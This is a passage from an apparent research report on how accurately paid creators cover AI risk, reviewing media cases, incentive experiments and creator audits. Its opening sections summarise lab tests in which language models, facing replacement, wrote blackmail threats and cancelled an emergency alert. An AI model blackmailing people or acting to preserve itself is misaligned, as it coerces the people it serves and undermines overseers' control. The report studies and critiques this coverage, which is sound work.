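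| The researchers "confirmed that the AI knew it would be committing murder". | Models wrote that cancelling the alert was a severe step. Whether such written reasoning reflects what drives a model's actions is uncertain. |

The narrator also leaves out the control runs and Anthropic's statement that it had never seen the behaviour in real use. The claim of neutrality is probably the worst of these problems. He asks whether the researchers had nudged the models, as a careful viewer would, and then falsely reassures viewers that they had not. The claim is partly true, since Salib thought the nudges were gentler than in an earlier experiment, which had told models that nothing mattered except their goal, but the researchers did still nudge the models.

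*When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?* covers the same paper and shows that a popular video can preserve the conditions attached to a finding. It opens with "Language models won't typically blackmail you" and explains that the behaviour has appeared only in the lab, with models backed into a corner. It repeats the phrase "extremely contrived" before it describes the server room. But it also states flatly that every well-known model will resort to blackmail if threatened. Its narrator had planned a different video, about models getting better at spotting tests, and scrapped it after reading that Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it took the scenario to be real. Reading the source properly meant discarding a script but produced a more surprising story, which is the hopeful possibility in Stewart and Plotkin's model.

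Spartz's only public defence so far seems to be that the detail is in the paper, which is true but doesn't answer the objection to the word "Literally". He told the Berkeley audience that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion", which may explain why the title worked but doesn't show that it was right. His account is the only evidence that changing the title caused the jump, and YouTube sometimes promotes a video late for other reasons.

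The reward for clicks is a likelier cause of this distortion than a quota. That reward affects a slow, well-informed creator as much as a hurried one. Species publishes about one video every 28 days, averaging 18 minutes, which should leave plenty of time for checking, and Spartz had evidently read the paper in some detail. In March 2026 the channel used the formula again in "It Begins: An AI Tried to Escape The Lab". A list that runs to May 2026 still shows the murder title.

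People with no wish to frighten anyone have also misreported the same experiment. Futurism, in a 2026 article that accuses AI companies of talking up threats to sell the solutions, wrote that Claude Opus 4 "ended up blackmailing a human user", but no such person existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer understated the result when it described a chatbot that "suggested it could resort to blackmail", because the models wrote the threat and sent it.

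### SciShow and its critics

The dispute over SciShow is harder to judge because the critics also made mistakes. In late 2025 the channel released "We've Lost Control of AI", which Hank Green presented and ControlAI sponsored. Two critics examined the episode closely. Carl Brown, a veteran programmer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, returned to the subject in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*. The blogger at fromjason.xyz published *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025).

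The blogger's best point is that Green left out the word "extinction" when he cited the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to compare that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The blogger's working notes, fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down*, include a rough fragment of the script in which Green says "addressing the risk of AI" and starts quoting only after that. If the fragment is accurate, he did not misquote anyone. But the omission changed the warning, and a listener could think the signatories meant job losses or fraud.

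This omission makes the warning milder, whereas critics of paid scaremongering would expect exaggeration. The blogger offers three guesses: that Green wanted to spare his viewers anxiety, that he was embarrassed, or that the video aimed to cause just enough concern to send people to ControlAI's website. The essay contains no evidence that settles which is right. Whatever the motive, the omission is a distortion that restoring one word would have fixed.

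The same essay is wrong about who signed the extinction statement. Green had said that the signatories included Nobel Prize winners, and the blogger replies that Green had confused the statement with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which lists harms such as mass unemployment and disinformation and does not mention extinction. But Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed the extinction statement, and both won Nobel Prizes in 2024. Brown acknowledges Hinton's signature in the list of sources. The essay also calls the Red Lines text the "original document", although it appeared in September 2025 and the extinction statement in May 2023.

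The critics are right that more laureates signed the Red Lines call. Brown lists eleven who signed only that one, though his count includes people who belonged to organisations that won the Peace Prize but did not win it themselves. A fuller episode could have quoted both texts. Leaving one out is a choice of emphasis, and it would mislead viewers only if they concluded that eminent scientists worry about nothing but extinction.

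Brown also rejects the episode's comparison between AI and nuclear technology. He notes that scientists announced the discovery of fission in January 1939 and the United States dropped the first atomic bombs six and a half years later, in August 1945, whereas neural networks (the technique behind today's AI) are many decades old. AI's progress looks slow by that measure, but very fast if measured from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Neither starting point is obviously correct, so Brown has shown that the comparison is loose but not that it is false.

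Two of Brown's objections concern tests of AI models. Green described a safety test of Claude, and Brown points out that Anthropic had switched off the model's safeguards for it. Evaluators do this to find out what a model could do if somebody got past its protections. Viewers still need to know the safeguards were off, just as viewers of the blackmail story need to know that the model's other options were blocked. If the episode left that out, this is Brown's most serious complaint. He also cites a rebuke from the International Mathematical Olympiad over OpenAI's announcement of its contest results. This objection is weaker, because organisers can object to how a company announces a result without disputing that its model solved the problems.

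The blogger also criticizes the sponsorship, arguing that ControlAI did more than place an advertisement in an independent video, because "The video itself is the advertisement." It makes the sponsor's case and ends by sending viewers to the sponsor's campaign page. That description seems fair, and the sponsorship is a good reason to check the script more carefully than usual, but it doesn't make any sentence in the script false. Brown, whom ControlAI had also approached about working together, said the group felt to him like a propaganda arm of the AI industry. Neither critic produced evidence of industry funding, and it would be strange for the industry to fund a group that wants to ban superintelligent AI.

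Green's statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer answered the general charge of one-sidedness by pointing to unsponsored interviews on his own channel. He had interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whom critics target most often, as well as people who think the companies exaggerate. He did not address the missing word or the disabled safeguards. He has responded more quickly on other matters. In August 2026, when viewers suspected that AI had written a line in one of his videos, he denied it but apologised publicly. Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* reports that he was troubled by how heavily he had come to rely on AI at an earlier stage of the work.

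### A warning too general to check

The most widely seen AI warning of 2026 contained little that anyone could correct. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. The post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

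Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is a judgement, so no document could prove it false, and a fact-checker who marked it "misleading" would only be taking a side. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" was easier to test, because it could be checked against the company's budgets and staffing. Coxon's former colleagues gave his post some firmer support. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, which Anthropic could rebut by producing one. A creator covering the affair would do better to build the video on Hubinger's statement than on Coxon's phrase.

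Opponents attacked Coxon rather than his warning. According to Huxiu, Elon Musk wrote that it "Seems like a setup" and later called the whole thing a psychological operation. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, also saw signs of manipulation, but neither man offered proof. Two of the details that fed their suspicion appear to be true, though Huxiu has them second-hand from CNN and Axios. Coxon had worked on the wording with friends in a shared document and lined up people to repost it, and he had been at Anthropic for only about four months. The preparation shows that he wanted to be heard, and his short time at Anthropic limits how much he can have seen there. Whether his warning is true doesn't depend on either detail or on its 100 million views.

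Most of the clear errors came in the retelling. Lichtenberg gives Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% odds of extinction within a decade, whereas Huxiu describes the outcome as the destruction of human civilisation, which some people might survive. Lichtenberg also drops Hubinger's view that the risk from current models is manageable, a qualifier that Huxiu had found missing nearly everywhere. He also writes that "over 100 million accounts on X" had shown how acceptable such fears have become, but that figure is the number of views. One account can view a post several times, and many people looked at this one to mock it.

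Later in the same article, Lichtenberg explains why the number proves so little. He describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. He suggests that Coxon's post was well received because the public had already turned against data centres. If so, its reach was a much better measure of the public mood in September 2026 than of the danger.

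### Why famous errors give no error rate

All of these cases became known because something about them drew attention. One video had 10 million views, a critic watched another three times, and a resignation was in the news for a week. Careful videos with few views don't get written about, and neither do errors that no one notices. The Frame fellows alone published more than 260 pieces in eight weeks. None appears above, which could mean that they were accurate or that nobody checked them. The same few well-known stories would exist whether 2% or 40% of AI risk content was misleading.

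The stories also don't isolate the effect of payment. Spartz stood to gain from views and SciShow had a sponsor, but the mistakes in Futurism and in Lichtenberg's article appeared in ordinary news outlets, and the blogger who got the signatories wrong was attacking paid content. The group is small, and its members differ in many ways besides how they were paid. Measuring how a quota or a bonus for views affects accuracy requires changing the terms of pay for some people but not others.

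## Experiments on quotas, pay, time pressure and audience rewards

No published experiment found so far has varied targets, bonuses, time limits or audience reactions for creators, but researchers have varied them for students, factory workers and people judging news headlines online. Quality suffered most clearly when people earned more for quantity and thought nobody would trace mistakes to them. Time pressure reduced quality less, and likes did not measurably reduce it.

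### Targets that people only just miss

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether a simple numerical quota tempts people to lie about their output. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make words from seven letters. Some students had only to do their best, others had a goal of nine words a round, and a third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they reached it. The goal was hard, since only about a tenth of the people in a pilot study had reached it.

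The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and marked whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They handed in their words and their claims separately, without names. An extra round with a unique set of letters let the researchers match each student's words to their claims.

| | Do your best | Goal of nine | Goal of nine, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which students reached nine | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
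| Rounds in which they claimed nine | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims after making exactly eight words | 14.8% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

The paid goal clearly increased false claims. The evidence on the unpaid goal is weaker, because its difference from the do-your-best group was significant only in a one-sided test. The difference between the two goal groups could easily be chance. Most students in every group were honest, and those who lied tended to do so after a near miss. Students with goals rarely claimed too little, so carelessness doesn't explain the pattern. The goals didn't raise output much either. Students averaged 5.5 words in the do-your-best group, 5.8 with an unpaid goal and 6.2 with a paid one, and these differences could also be chance.

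Anyone can count a creator's posts, so the creator can't lie about the number, but they can overstate how carefully they checked each one. A funder who asks for five posts a week and the creator's word that all five are fact-checked creates conditions close to those of this experiment. The creator would be most tempted to overstate their checking on Friday evening, with four posts checked and the fifth nearly done.

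Schweitzer and colleagues expected goals to do less harm when other people can see the results, and thought people might respond differently to goals they set themselves. Trazzi's plan for one to three clips a day was public and his own, so their experiment gives little reason to worry about it. The experiment also measured lying, whereas most errors in AI risk content are probably honest mistakes.

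### Bonuses for quantity

Factory work provides better evidence on honest mistakes. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested the prediction of Holmström and Milgrom's model that paying for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. Between 2009 and 2012, they studied 126 workers who packed clocks and alarms or fitted small parts in five factories in Fujian, China. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of it, and they kept no record of who had made a faulty item.

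After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day with a bonus and about a day without one, in random order. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target and came to roughly 40% of normal pay. Without the bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Inspectors secretly examined every item and traced each defect to the person responsible.

Workers produced 16% more with the bonus than with the letter alone. Their defect rate also rose, to 1.6% of possible mistakes, compared with 1.2% with the letter and 0.9% at the start. The increase of about a third between the letter and the bonus narrowly missed statistical significance. A statistical model that compares each worker with their own earlier results found a clear effect and put the increase at 72%. But that model uses logarithms, which work badly with zeros, and a quarter of the hours had no defects. The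 plain averages are probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

The extra output outweighed the extra defects, so a factory that can throw away defective clocks might still want the bonus. A creator can't as easily retract a false claim that a million people have heard.

The effect depended heavily on how workers were normally paid. The bonus raised output by 29% and defects by 97% among workers on a flat hourly wage, according to the same kind of model. For those already on piece rates, output rose by less than 4% and defects did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues kept this conclusion in the version they published in 2018. They suspect that piece-rate workers were already working about as fast as they could. This comparison is less reliable than the one between bonus and letter because the hourly and piece-rate workers were in different factories making different products.

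If the pattern carries over to creators, funders should be most careful about adding a bonus per post to a stipend. A fellow whose living costs are covered resembles the flat-wage workers, while a YouTuber who lives on advertising revenue resembles the piece-rate workers and may respond less to one more bonus. The YouTuber may still be inaccurate, because years of working for views may have led them to cut back on checking long ago. The factory experiment could not detect drops in quality that happened before it began.

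The letter raised output by about 9% over the baseline. The statistical model showed no increase in defects, although the plain averages rose slightly. A funder who wants more videos might try showing interest before offering money.

### Why it matters whether anyone can see the quality

Earlier field experiments had found much weaker trade-offs between quantity and quality, or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because in most of those experiments the workers knew someone could see the quality of their work. Hossain and List had offered quantity bonuses in one of the same factories, for tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. In a well-known study of car windscreen fitters, workers earned piece rates but had to replace any windscreen they fitted badly at their own expense.

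In the case closest to a creator's work, Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid academics reviewing papers for the *Journal of Public Economics* to send in their reports before a deadline. The reviewers became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, got no worse, but their anonymous reports to the papers' writers became slightly shorter. Paying these skilled reviewers for speed did little harm.

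An AI risk creator usually works under a public name, like the reviewer writing to the editor. But the editor can judge a review, while most viewers can't tell whether a creator has read the paper. A funder could check this by regularly examining a sample of posts. Hong and colleagues recommend something similar for jobs in which paying for every kind of performance is impractical. They say employers should at least try to observe the performance they don't pay for, and perhaps publish what they find.

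Some evidence weighs against reducing pay for quantity. In one experiment that Hong and colleagues review, workers on piece rates produced better work than workers on a flat wage. In another, people entering data made fewer errors after receiving a more generous flat wage, though they didn't work faster. Pay can affect quality through goodwill as well as how people divide their effort between quantity and quality, so a low stipend with no quota doesn't necessarily protect quality.

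### Judging headlines in a hurry

A quota might also cause errors by leaving people less time to think. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 Americans to judge 16 true and 16 false political headlines. Half the participants had unlimited time, and half had six seconds per headline, slightly less than people typically took in a trial without a limit. Participants with unlimited time got 72.7% right and those with the limit got 69.6%, or about one more mistake in 32 headlines.

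The hurried participants became equally worse at recognising true headlines and false ones, so they did not become more gullible in general. This gives some reason to expect haste to produce mistakes in both directions, with creators understating real dangers as well as exaggerating them.

In the main experiment of *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), which had 1,012 participants, one group judged each headline within seven seconds while memorising a pattern of dots. They then saw the same headline again and could reconsider for as long as they wanted. They believed more false headlines in their first answers than in their second, but believed true ones about equally often. This effect was more one-sided than the one Sultan and colleagues found, which may be partly because the memory task limited people's attention as well as their time.

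In Bago and colleagues' experiment, participants favoured headlines that suited their party, but no more after reflection than before it. Some psychologists argue that committed people use extra time mainly to defend what they want to believe, but this experiment showed no sign of that. Sultan and colleagues did find that, among people without a time limit, those who scored higher on a reasoning test let their politics influence their answers somewhat more. More checking time should therefore help a creator committed to reducing AI risk catch errors, but it may not remove a preference for alarming findings.

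In the experiment by Sultan and colleagues, familiarity influenced judgements more than politics did. Participants were much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, and they were worse at telling true from false among the headlines they recognised. People who work on AI risk hear the same few stories repeatedly, so a creator may feel no need to check details such as whether the executive in the blackmail story was real.

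These experiments were single sessions with headlines that the researchers had chosen. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) tested time pressure in daily life. For two weeks, 110 people received three news items a day on their phones, soon after publication. An AI model had rewritten some of the items to include a falsehood. Some items, chosen at random, disappeared after seven seconds, but people could take as long as they liked to judge them.

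On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated true news about a point higher than false news. The reading limit narrowed that gap by roughly a quarter, almost entirely because participants found false items more believable. It had no measurable effect on what they were willing to share, but they were willing to share only 11% of true items and 7% of false ones, so this result may not hold for people who share more often.

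Seven seconds is too short to look anything up, so all three experiments measure the effects of hasty judgement, not of skipped research. A creator whose checking time falls from four hours to 40 minutes can still think carefully about each claim, but no longer has time to read the appendix in which the researchers describe their control runs. Time pressure could reduce accuracy more than these experiments suggest, because thinking carefully doesn't help creators find a qualifier they haven't read.

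### Likes, trust and payment for accuracy

Critics of social media often say likes teach people to share carelessly. An experiment can test this by measuring how likes affect sharing discernment, which is the percentage of true posts people share minus the percentage of false posts they share. Someone who shares 30% of true posts and 12% of false ones has a discernment of 18 percentage points.

In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) built a simulated platform with 100 posts from a fact-checking site, half of them true. Participants chose which posts to share and then saw how many other users had supposedly just reacted. The reactions came from an earlier group, who had used "trust" and "distrust" buttons more accurately than "like" and "dislike" buttons. Among the 288 participants in the main test, discernment was 8.4 points with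 no feedback, 8.5 with likes or dislikes, and 18 with trust or distrust.

Likes did no harm compared with no feedback, but they also did no good, because true and false posts earned similar numbers of them. A second test, with 391 people, used both buttons in each pair (trust and distrust, like and dislike). It gave the same ranking at lower levels, and the small difference between likes and no feedback could again be chance. The trust buttons did not reduce activity on the platform. In the second test, people shared 36% of posts when they saw trust and distrust, and 30% when they saw likes and dislikes.

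This is the most encouraging result in this area for rewarding accuracy without losing reach. But it depends on an audience that knows what to trust. The people who reacted were judging political and general news, which most adults know something about. Few viewers can tell whether a model's blackmail rate came from a test that blocked the model's other options. An audience that already fears AI might also press "trust" to mean "I agree". Even in the experiment, Democrats used the trust buttons considerably more accurately than Republicans.

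Rewards might cause harm slowly, by forming habits that wouldn't show up in an hour on a simulated platform. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that likes and comments train people to share automatically, without considering whether the content is true. In their first study, which had 200 participants, the 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 37% of the false headlines shared. People with strong habits shared 43% of true headlines and 38% of false ones, compared with 15% and 6% for people with weak habits.

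Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025), from a project that checks published psychology research, lists serious problems with the paper's second study and finds many of the same ones in the first and third. Most of the percentages are a statistical model's predictions, not counts of what people did. The "weak habit" group is defined by a score of 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1, so nobody could belong to it. None of the three studies checked for inattentive participants. Someone clicking at random would appear to have a strong habit and would share true and false headlines about equally, which is the pattern the paper describes.

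Transparent Replications found that the link between habit and poor discernment remained in the second study after a correction, but was much smaller. The project did not attempt a replication. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious the problems are. Even without those problems, these three studies would not show that likes caused the habits, because they measured habits that people already had.

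Their fourth study did vary the rewards, and it had fewer of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 601 people to three kinds of training, one of which rewarded accuracy over 80 rounds of sharing decisions. They concluded that such rewards can build habits of sharing true information. This fits the result with the trust buttons. Both suggest that people often know more about what is true than one would guess from what they share.

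Payment can raise or lower accuracy, depending on what it rewards. Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans and paid some of them for judging political headlines correctly. The payments improved accuracy and reduced partisan bias by about 30%. But accuracy fell when the researchers paid people to identify headlines that their political allies would like. Of the conditions in these experiments, this one most resembles the position of a creator who earns money by pleasing a sympathetic audience.

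The payments for accuracy mainly made people more willing to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. They did much less to reduce belief in false headlines that favoured their own. A similar bonus might encourage AI risk creators to mention the control runs or quote a sceptic fairly, but not to remove a pleasing exaggeration. Rewards for accuracy also can't fully offset time pressure. Sultan and colleagues paid every participant five pence per correct answer, and those who were hurried still did worse.

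### Negative words and clicks

Upworthy's headline tests offer the best evidence on what a creator has to write to win attention, which none of these experiments shows. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed tests of about 105,000 headline versions that drew some 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. At Upworthy's usual click rate, that is three or four extra clicks per 10,000 showings. Each test compared headlines for the same story, so the result can't simply mean that grim stories are more interesting, but headlines with more negative words may also have differed in other ways.

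Such a small effect matters mostly to someone who tests every title and always keeps the one that does best. It can't explain the jump in views Spartz reported after changing his title, since "blackmail" and "murder" are both negative words.

Moral and emotional language may spread further than language that is only negative. *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy*, a review of research on platforms, cites work by Brady and colleagues that linked moral and emotional words to about 20% more sharing per tweet. But Twitter users chose their own words and topics, so the words may not have caused all the extra sharing.

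A negative headline can be as accurate as any other. "AI chose blackmail in a staged test" is just as negative as the false title "AI caught blackmailing its boss". But a creator who chased negative words would favour darker subjects over, say, a safety method that worked. Over time, that emphasis could mislead an audience even if every title were true.

### From survey participants to people who write scripts

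The main difference between these experiments and creating AI risk content is the task. In the headline experiments, participants only judged or shared sentences that researchers supplied. They could not make the writing faults typical of the cases of distorted AI findings, such as dropping a qualifier, choosing a misleading comparison or describing an invented executive as "a human employee". The false headlines were also mostly fabrications, which are easier to spot than a real result with its conditions missing.

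Creators should be more accurate than these participants, and perhaps less sensitive to a single bonus. They know more about AI than the American participants knew about the headlines they saw, and they can open the original paper. They also have a reputation to protect for years, while the factory workers probably expected their bonus to last a day.

It is harder to judge how belief in the cause affects accuracy. A clock factory worker has no cause to promote, but a creator who expects AI to kill people may check claims more carefully, for fear of discrediting the warning, or less carefully, because an alarming result confirms what they already think. The political headline results are somewhat relevant, since those participants also cared who was right, and their partisan bias remained even when they had time to reflect. But a creator who publishes a false claim may have to defend it in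 public, a risk people don't face when they share a headline that favors their party.

The experiments are therefore more useful for identifying which arrangements to worry about than for estimating how many errors to expect. The evidence is strongest against paying a bonus for quantity on top of a stipend when nobody checks the posts. A time limit alone has a small but fairly consistent effect on accuracy. Likes have no demonstrated effect on accuracy in the short run, and the evidence that they do harm through habit is too weak to rely on.

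A funder could close much of the gap by copying the design of the Fujian factory experiment. Frame's second cohort has 14 fellows, too few to divide into two groups, because one unusually careful fellow could change the result. Each fellow could instead spend half of a residency on a plain stipend and half with a bonus per post, in random order. Assessors who didn't know which half a post came from could then compare its claims with their sources. Because the posts are public, the assessors would not need to work in secret as the factory inspectors did. But the fellows should not know in advance which posts the assessors will check.

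## Surveys and audits of working creators

Until a funder runs such an experiment, evidence about working creators has to come from surveys and content audits. In a survey, creators describe their own habits, but they may check their facts more or less than they say, so their answers can't establish an error rate. In a content audit, researchers score a sample of published posts against a stated standard. They can count errors this way but usually can't establish what caused them.

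### What creators say about checking

The most widely quoted figure, that 62% of creators do not verify information before sharing it, comes from UNESCO's *Behind the Screens* (2024), a survey led by Louisa Ha of Bowling Green State University. In August and September 2024, the survey company Qualtrics questioned 500 members of its paid panel in eight languages, all of whom posted publicly and had at least 1,000 followers. Quotas set the number from each language group and an equal gender split.

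Respondents picked the description that best fitted them:

| Habit | Share of creators |
|---|---|
| Checks information before sharing it | 36.9% |
| Shares without checking if they trust the source | 33.5% |
| Shares what seems entertaining or useful without checking | 15.8% |
| Checks news but nothing else | 13.2% |
| Other | 0.6% |

The 62% combines the three middle rows, so it includes someone who checks every news story but not a recipe, and someone who trusts a good scientific journal. Only 15.8% chose the plainly careless answer. UN Geneva (2024) rounded the total to two-thirds in a headline and wrote that 62% "lack basic fact-checking practices", which hides these distinctions.

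When UNESCO asked creators how they mainly judge whether an online source is credible, 41.7% chose its likes and views, and 17% chose the evidence it offers. A creator who judges sources by popularity would treat a video with 10 million views as a good source on Anthropic's blackmail experiment and would repeat any mistakes in it.

The sample doesn't closely resemble the creators AI safety groups hire. About 68% had fewer than 10,000 followers, 30% earned nothing from their posts, and the most common subject was fashion and lifestyle. Only 29 people (5.8%) said they mainly wanted to promote a cause. The results are probably a better guide to newcomers than to established science educators. UNESCO published no breakdown of checking habits by income or output, so the survey can't show whether paid or busy creators check less.

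The Media Online's *UNESCO study reveals risks facing South Africa’s digital creators* (2026) reports that 36% of creators in a smaller South African survey did not consistently verify information before sharing it. The trade site Net Influencer adds that 34% relied on likes and views as a key sign of credibility. Only 48 creators took part, so 36% is about 17 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from 22% to 50%. The question also seems to have been worded differently, so the drop from 62% is not evidence that creators have improved.

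### Pressure to keep posting

In Patreon's 2025 *State of Create* report, 75% of the 1,000 US creators surveyed said that platforms punish people who don't publish constantly. According to Net Influencer, 78% said that algorithms affect what they make. Patreon lets fans pay creators directly, so it benefits when creators distrust platforms that depend on advertising. Still, creators who believe that YouTube punishes gaps will hurry whether or not it does.

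MarketingProfs reports that 52% of 1,000 US creators surveyed in January 2026 posted at least daily, and 37% spent five to ten hours a week creating content. Someone who posted once a day and worked those hours would have 43 to 86 minutes per post, including filming and editing. That might be enough time to make a post with a joke or a recipe, but not one explaining a new research paper.

PodcastVideos' *Creator Mental Health Study Shows Rising Burnout & Financial Strain* reports that 66% of 542 North American creators surveyed felt stress over how their posts performed. One creator quoted in Entrepreneur's *I Can't Afford to Take Breaks* said, "if I don't post, I don't get paid". In the largest recent survey, of 5,095 creators in mid-2026, the content demands of audiences and brands caused tension for more than four in ten, according to EMARKETER's *Audience and Brand Content Demands Drive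 Tension* (2026).

These answers make it likely that many creators feel something like a quota even when no contract sets one. They don't show that creators who feel it more strongly check their posts less. A researcher could test this by asking creators how many posts they published last week and how long they spent checking them, then auditing the same posts.

### How auditors define an error

Audits produce very different error rates partly because researchers define errors differently. In *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis*, Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues (2025) looked for missing information in posts about five tests that companies promote to healthy people, such as full-body MRI scans and blood tests for many cancers at once. These tests can lead to overdiagnosis, in which a doctor finds a condition that would never have harmed the patient.

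In January 2024 the researchers opened new Instagram and TikTok accounts and searched for each test. They took the top results until they had 100 English-language posts per test on each platform, all from accounts with more than 1,000 followers. Later exclusions left 982 posts. Two people independently coded at least a fifth of the posts on each test, and one person coded the rest once the two agreed well enough.

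Benefits appeared in 87.1% of the posts, harms in 14.7% and overdiagnosis in 6.1%. Nickel and colleagues called most of the posts misleading because about 85% left out the harms. They did not check whether each claimed benefit was true, so that figure measures omissions, not false statements. A similar audit of videos about the blackmail experiment could count how many mention that the researchers had blocked the model's other options.

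Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, leads a project that looks for false or misleading claims instead. For the *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), Science Feedback and its partners collected 3.3 million posts, mostly from October 2025, from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They searched for about 100 keywords in each language, covering health, climate, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics. After an AI model filtered out irrelevant posts, they drew a sample of 500 per platform in each country for fact-checkers to read. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000.

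The fact-checkers counted a post as misinformation if it stated or clearly implied a verifiably false or misleading claim that might cause public harm. A second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of the posts and agreed with the first 85% of the time. Misinformation made up 25% of the sample on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. TikTok's figure had risen from about 20% in the first round, in spring 2025.

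The sample covered only contentious subjects, and half the keywords were terms common in misleading posts, such as "climate scam", so the one-quarter figure for false content does not apply to TikTok as a whole. The figures are also weighted by views, so they describe what audiences see rather than how often a typical creator makes a mistake.

These percentages exclude posts that support a misleading narrative without stating a falsehood. Science Feedback put those posts in a separate "borderline" category. Much of the misleading emphasis in AI risk content would probably fall there, so an auditor who checked only for false claims would miss it.

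Audits of science videos come closer to AI risk content. *Scrolling through science* (Morais and Fernandes) examined the accuracy of science videos by popular TikTok creators. SciCommBites, a site that summarises research on science communication, reports that many of these creators had relevant education but often oversimplified facts or gave no proper citations. This suggests hiring qualified creators won't be enough to keep content accurate. *Science on the Feed* (van der Tuin, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, includes AI among its subjects, but it analyses how 30 TikTok videos communicate and doesn't score their accuracy. None of these studies measures how often AI risk videos are wrong.

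### Whether paid accounts make more errors

In 68% of the posts in the medical audit, the account holder had a visible financial interest, such as a discount code, a sponsorship or a test to sell. The odds that these posts mentioned harms were about a quarter of the odds for other posts. Combined with the totals, this implies that about 8% of these posts mentioned harms, compared with 28% of the rest.

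Some of that gap comes from differences between the tests:

| Test | Posts with a financial interest | Posts that mention harms |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test for many cancers | 45% | 30% |
| Full-body MRI | 50% | 20% |
| Testosterone | 73% | 5% |
| "Egg-timer" fertility test | 84% | 12% |
| Gut bacteria | 88% | 7% |

Posts about the two tests with the fewest financial interests also mentioned harms most often, perhaps because the dangers of scans and cancer tests are better known. If money made no difference among posts about the same test, about 13% of posts with a financial interest and 19% of the others would still mention harms because of the mix of tests alone. This six-point difference is a third of the observed gap. Nickel and colleagues did not adjust for the type of test, so their odds ratio probably exaggerates the effect of money, though most of the gap remains unexplained.

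Payment may not have caused the rest of the gap either. A clinic that wants its scans promoted will choose someone who already likes them, and that person might have ignored the harms without being paid. The category also combines sponsored creators with companies selling their own tests. AI safety groups choose creators in a similar way, so if the creators they fund exaggerated more than others, the funding might have caused it, or the groups might have picked people who already exaggerated.

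On YouTube and Facebook, Science Feedback found signs of platform pay less often among "low-credibility" accounts than among "high-credibility" ones, which almost always share credible information. On YouTube, 81% of eligible low-credibility channels appeared to earn advertising money, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. On Facebook the figures were 22% and 51%. These differences don't show that advertising money makes creators accurate, because platforms may withdraw pay from accounts that break their rules, and professional news outlets are more likely to seek it. The other four platforms gave too little information for a comparison, and YouTube's figures cover only whether a channel was paid, not how much.

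The "low-credibility" label can also make prolific creators look less credible even if speed has no effect on their accuracy. In part of the study, an account received the label if it shared at least two misleading posts, however many accurate ones it also shared. If two creators each get 2% of their posts wrong, the one who publishes four posts in a month has a 0.2% chance of getting two or more wrong, while the one who publishes 60 has a 34% chance.

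Relative to their number of followers, low-credibility accounts also received more likes, comments and shares per post than high-credibility accounts: about 11 times as many on YouTube, 10 times as many on X and twice as many on TikTok. Science Feedback calls this a "misinformation premium", but falsehood may not be the cause. The high-credibility group included many news organisations and scientific institutions, which people may follow without wanting to reply. A third group, which often shared opinions and fitted neither label, did even better than the low-credibility group on X, TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn, so creators with strong opinions may not need false claims to win attention there. On YouTube and Facebook, the low-credibility group did best.

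### Videos made only for views

The clearest recent case of a business built on views comes from political commentary rather than AI risk. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026), an investigation for the news site Semafor, traced a network of YouTube channels to Virelox, a company founded by a young YouTuber named Caleb Chan. The hosts attacked Democratic politicians while posing as independent commentators, but they were "ghost creators" hired to read scripts that AI seemed to have written or helped write. One casting call required hosts to deliver each video within 24 hours, and another offered $26 per video. The network drew more than 45 million views in a few months.

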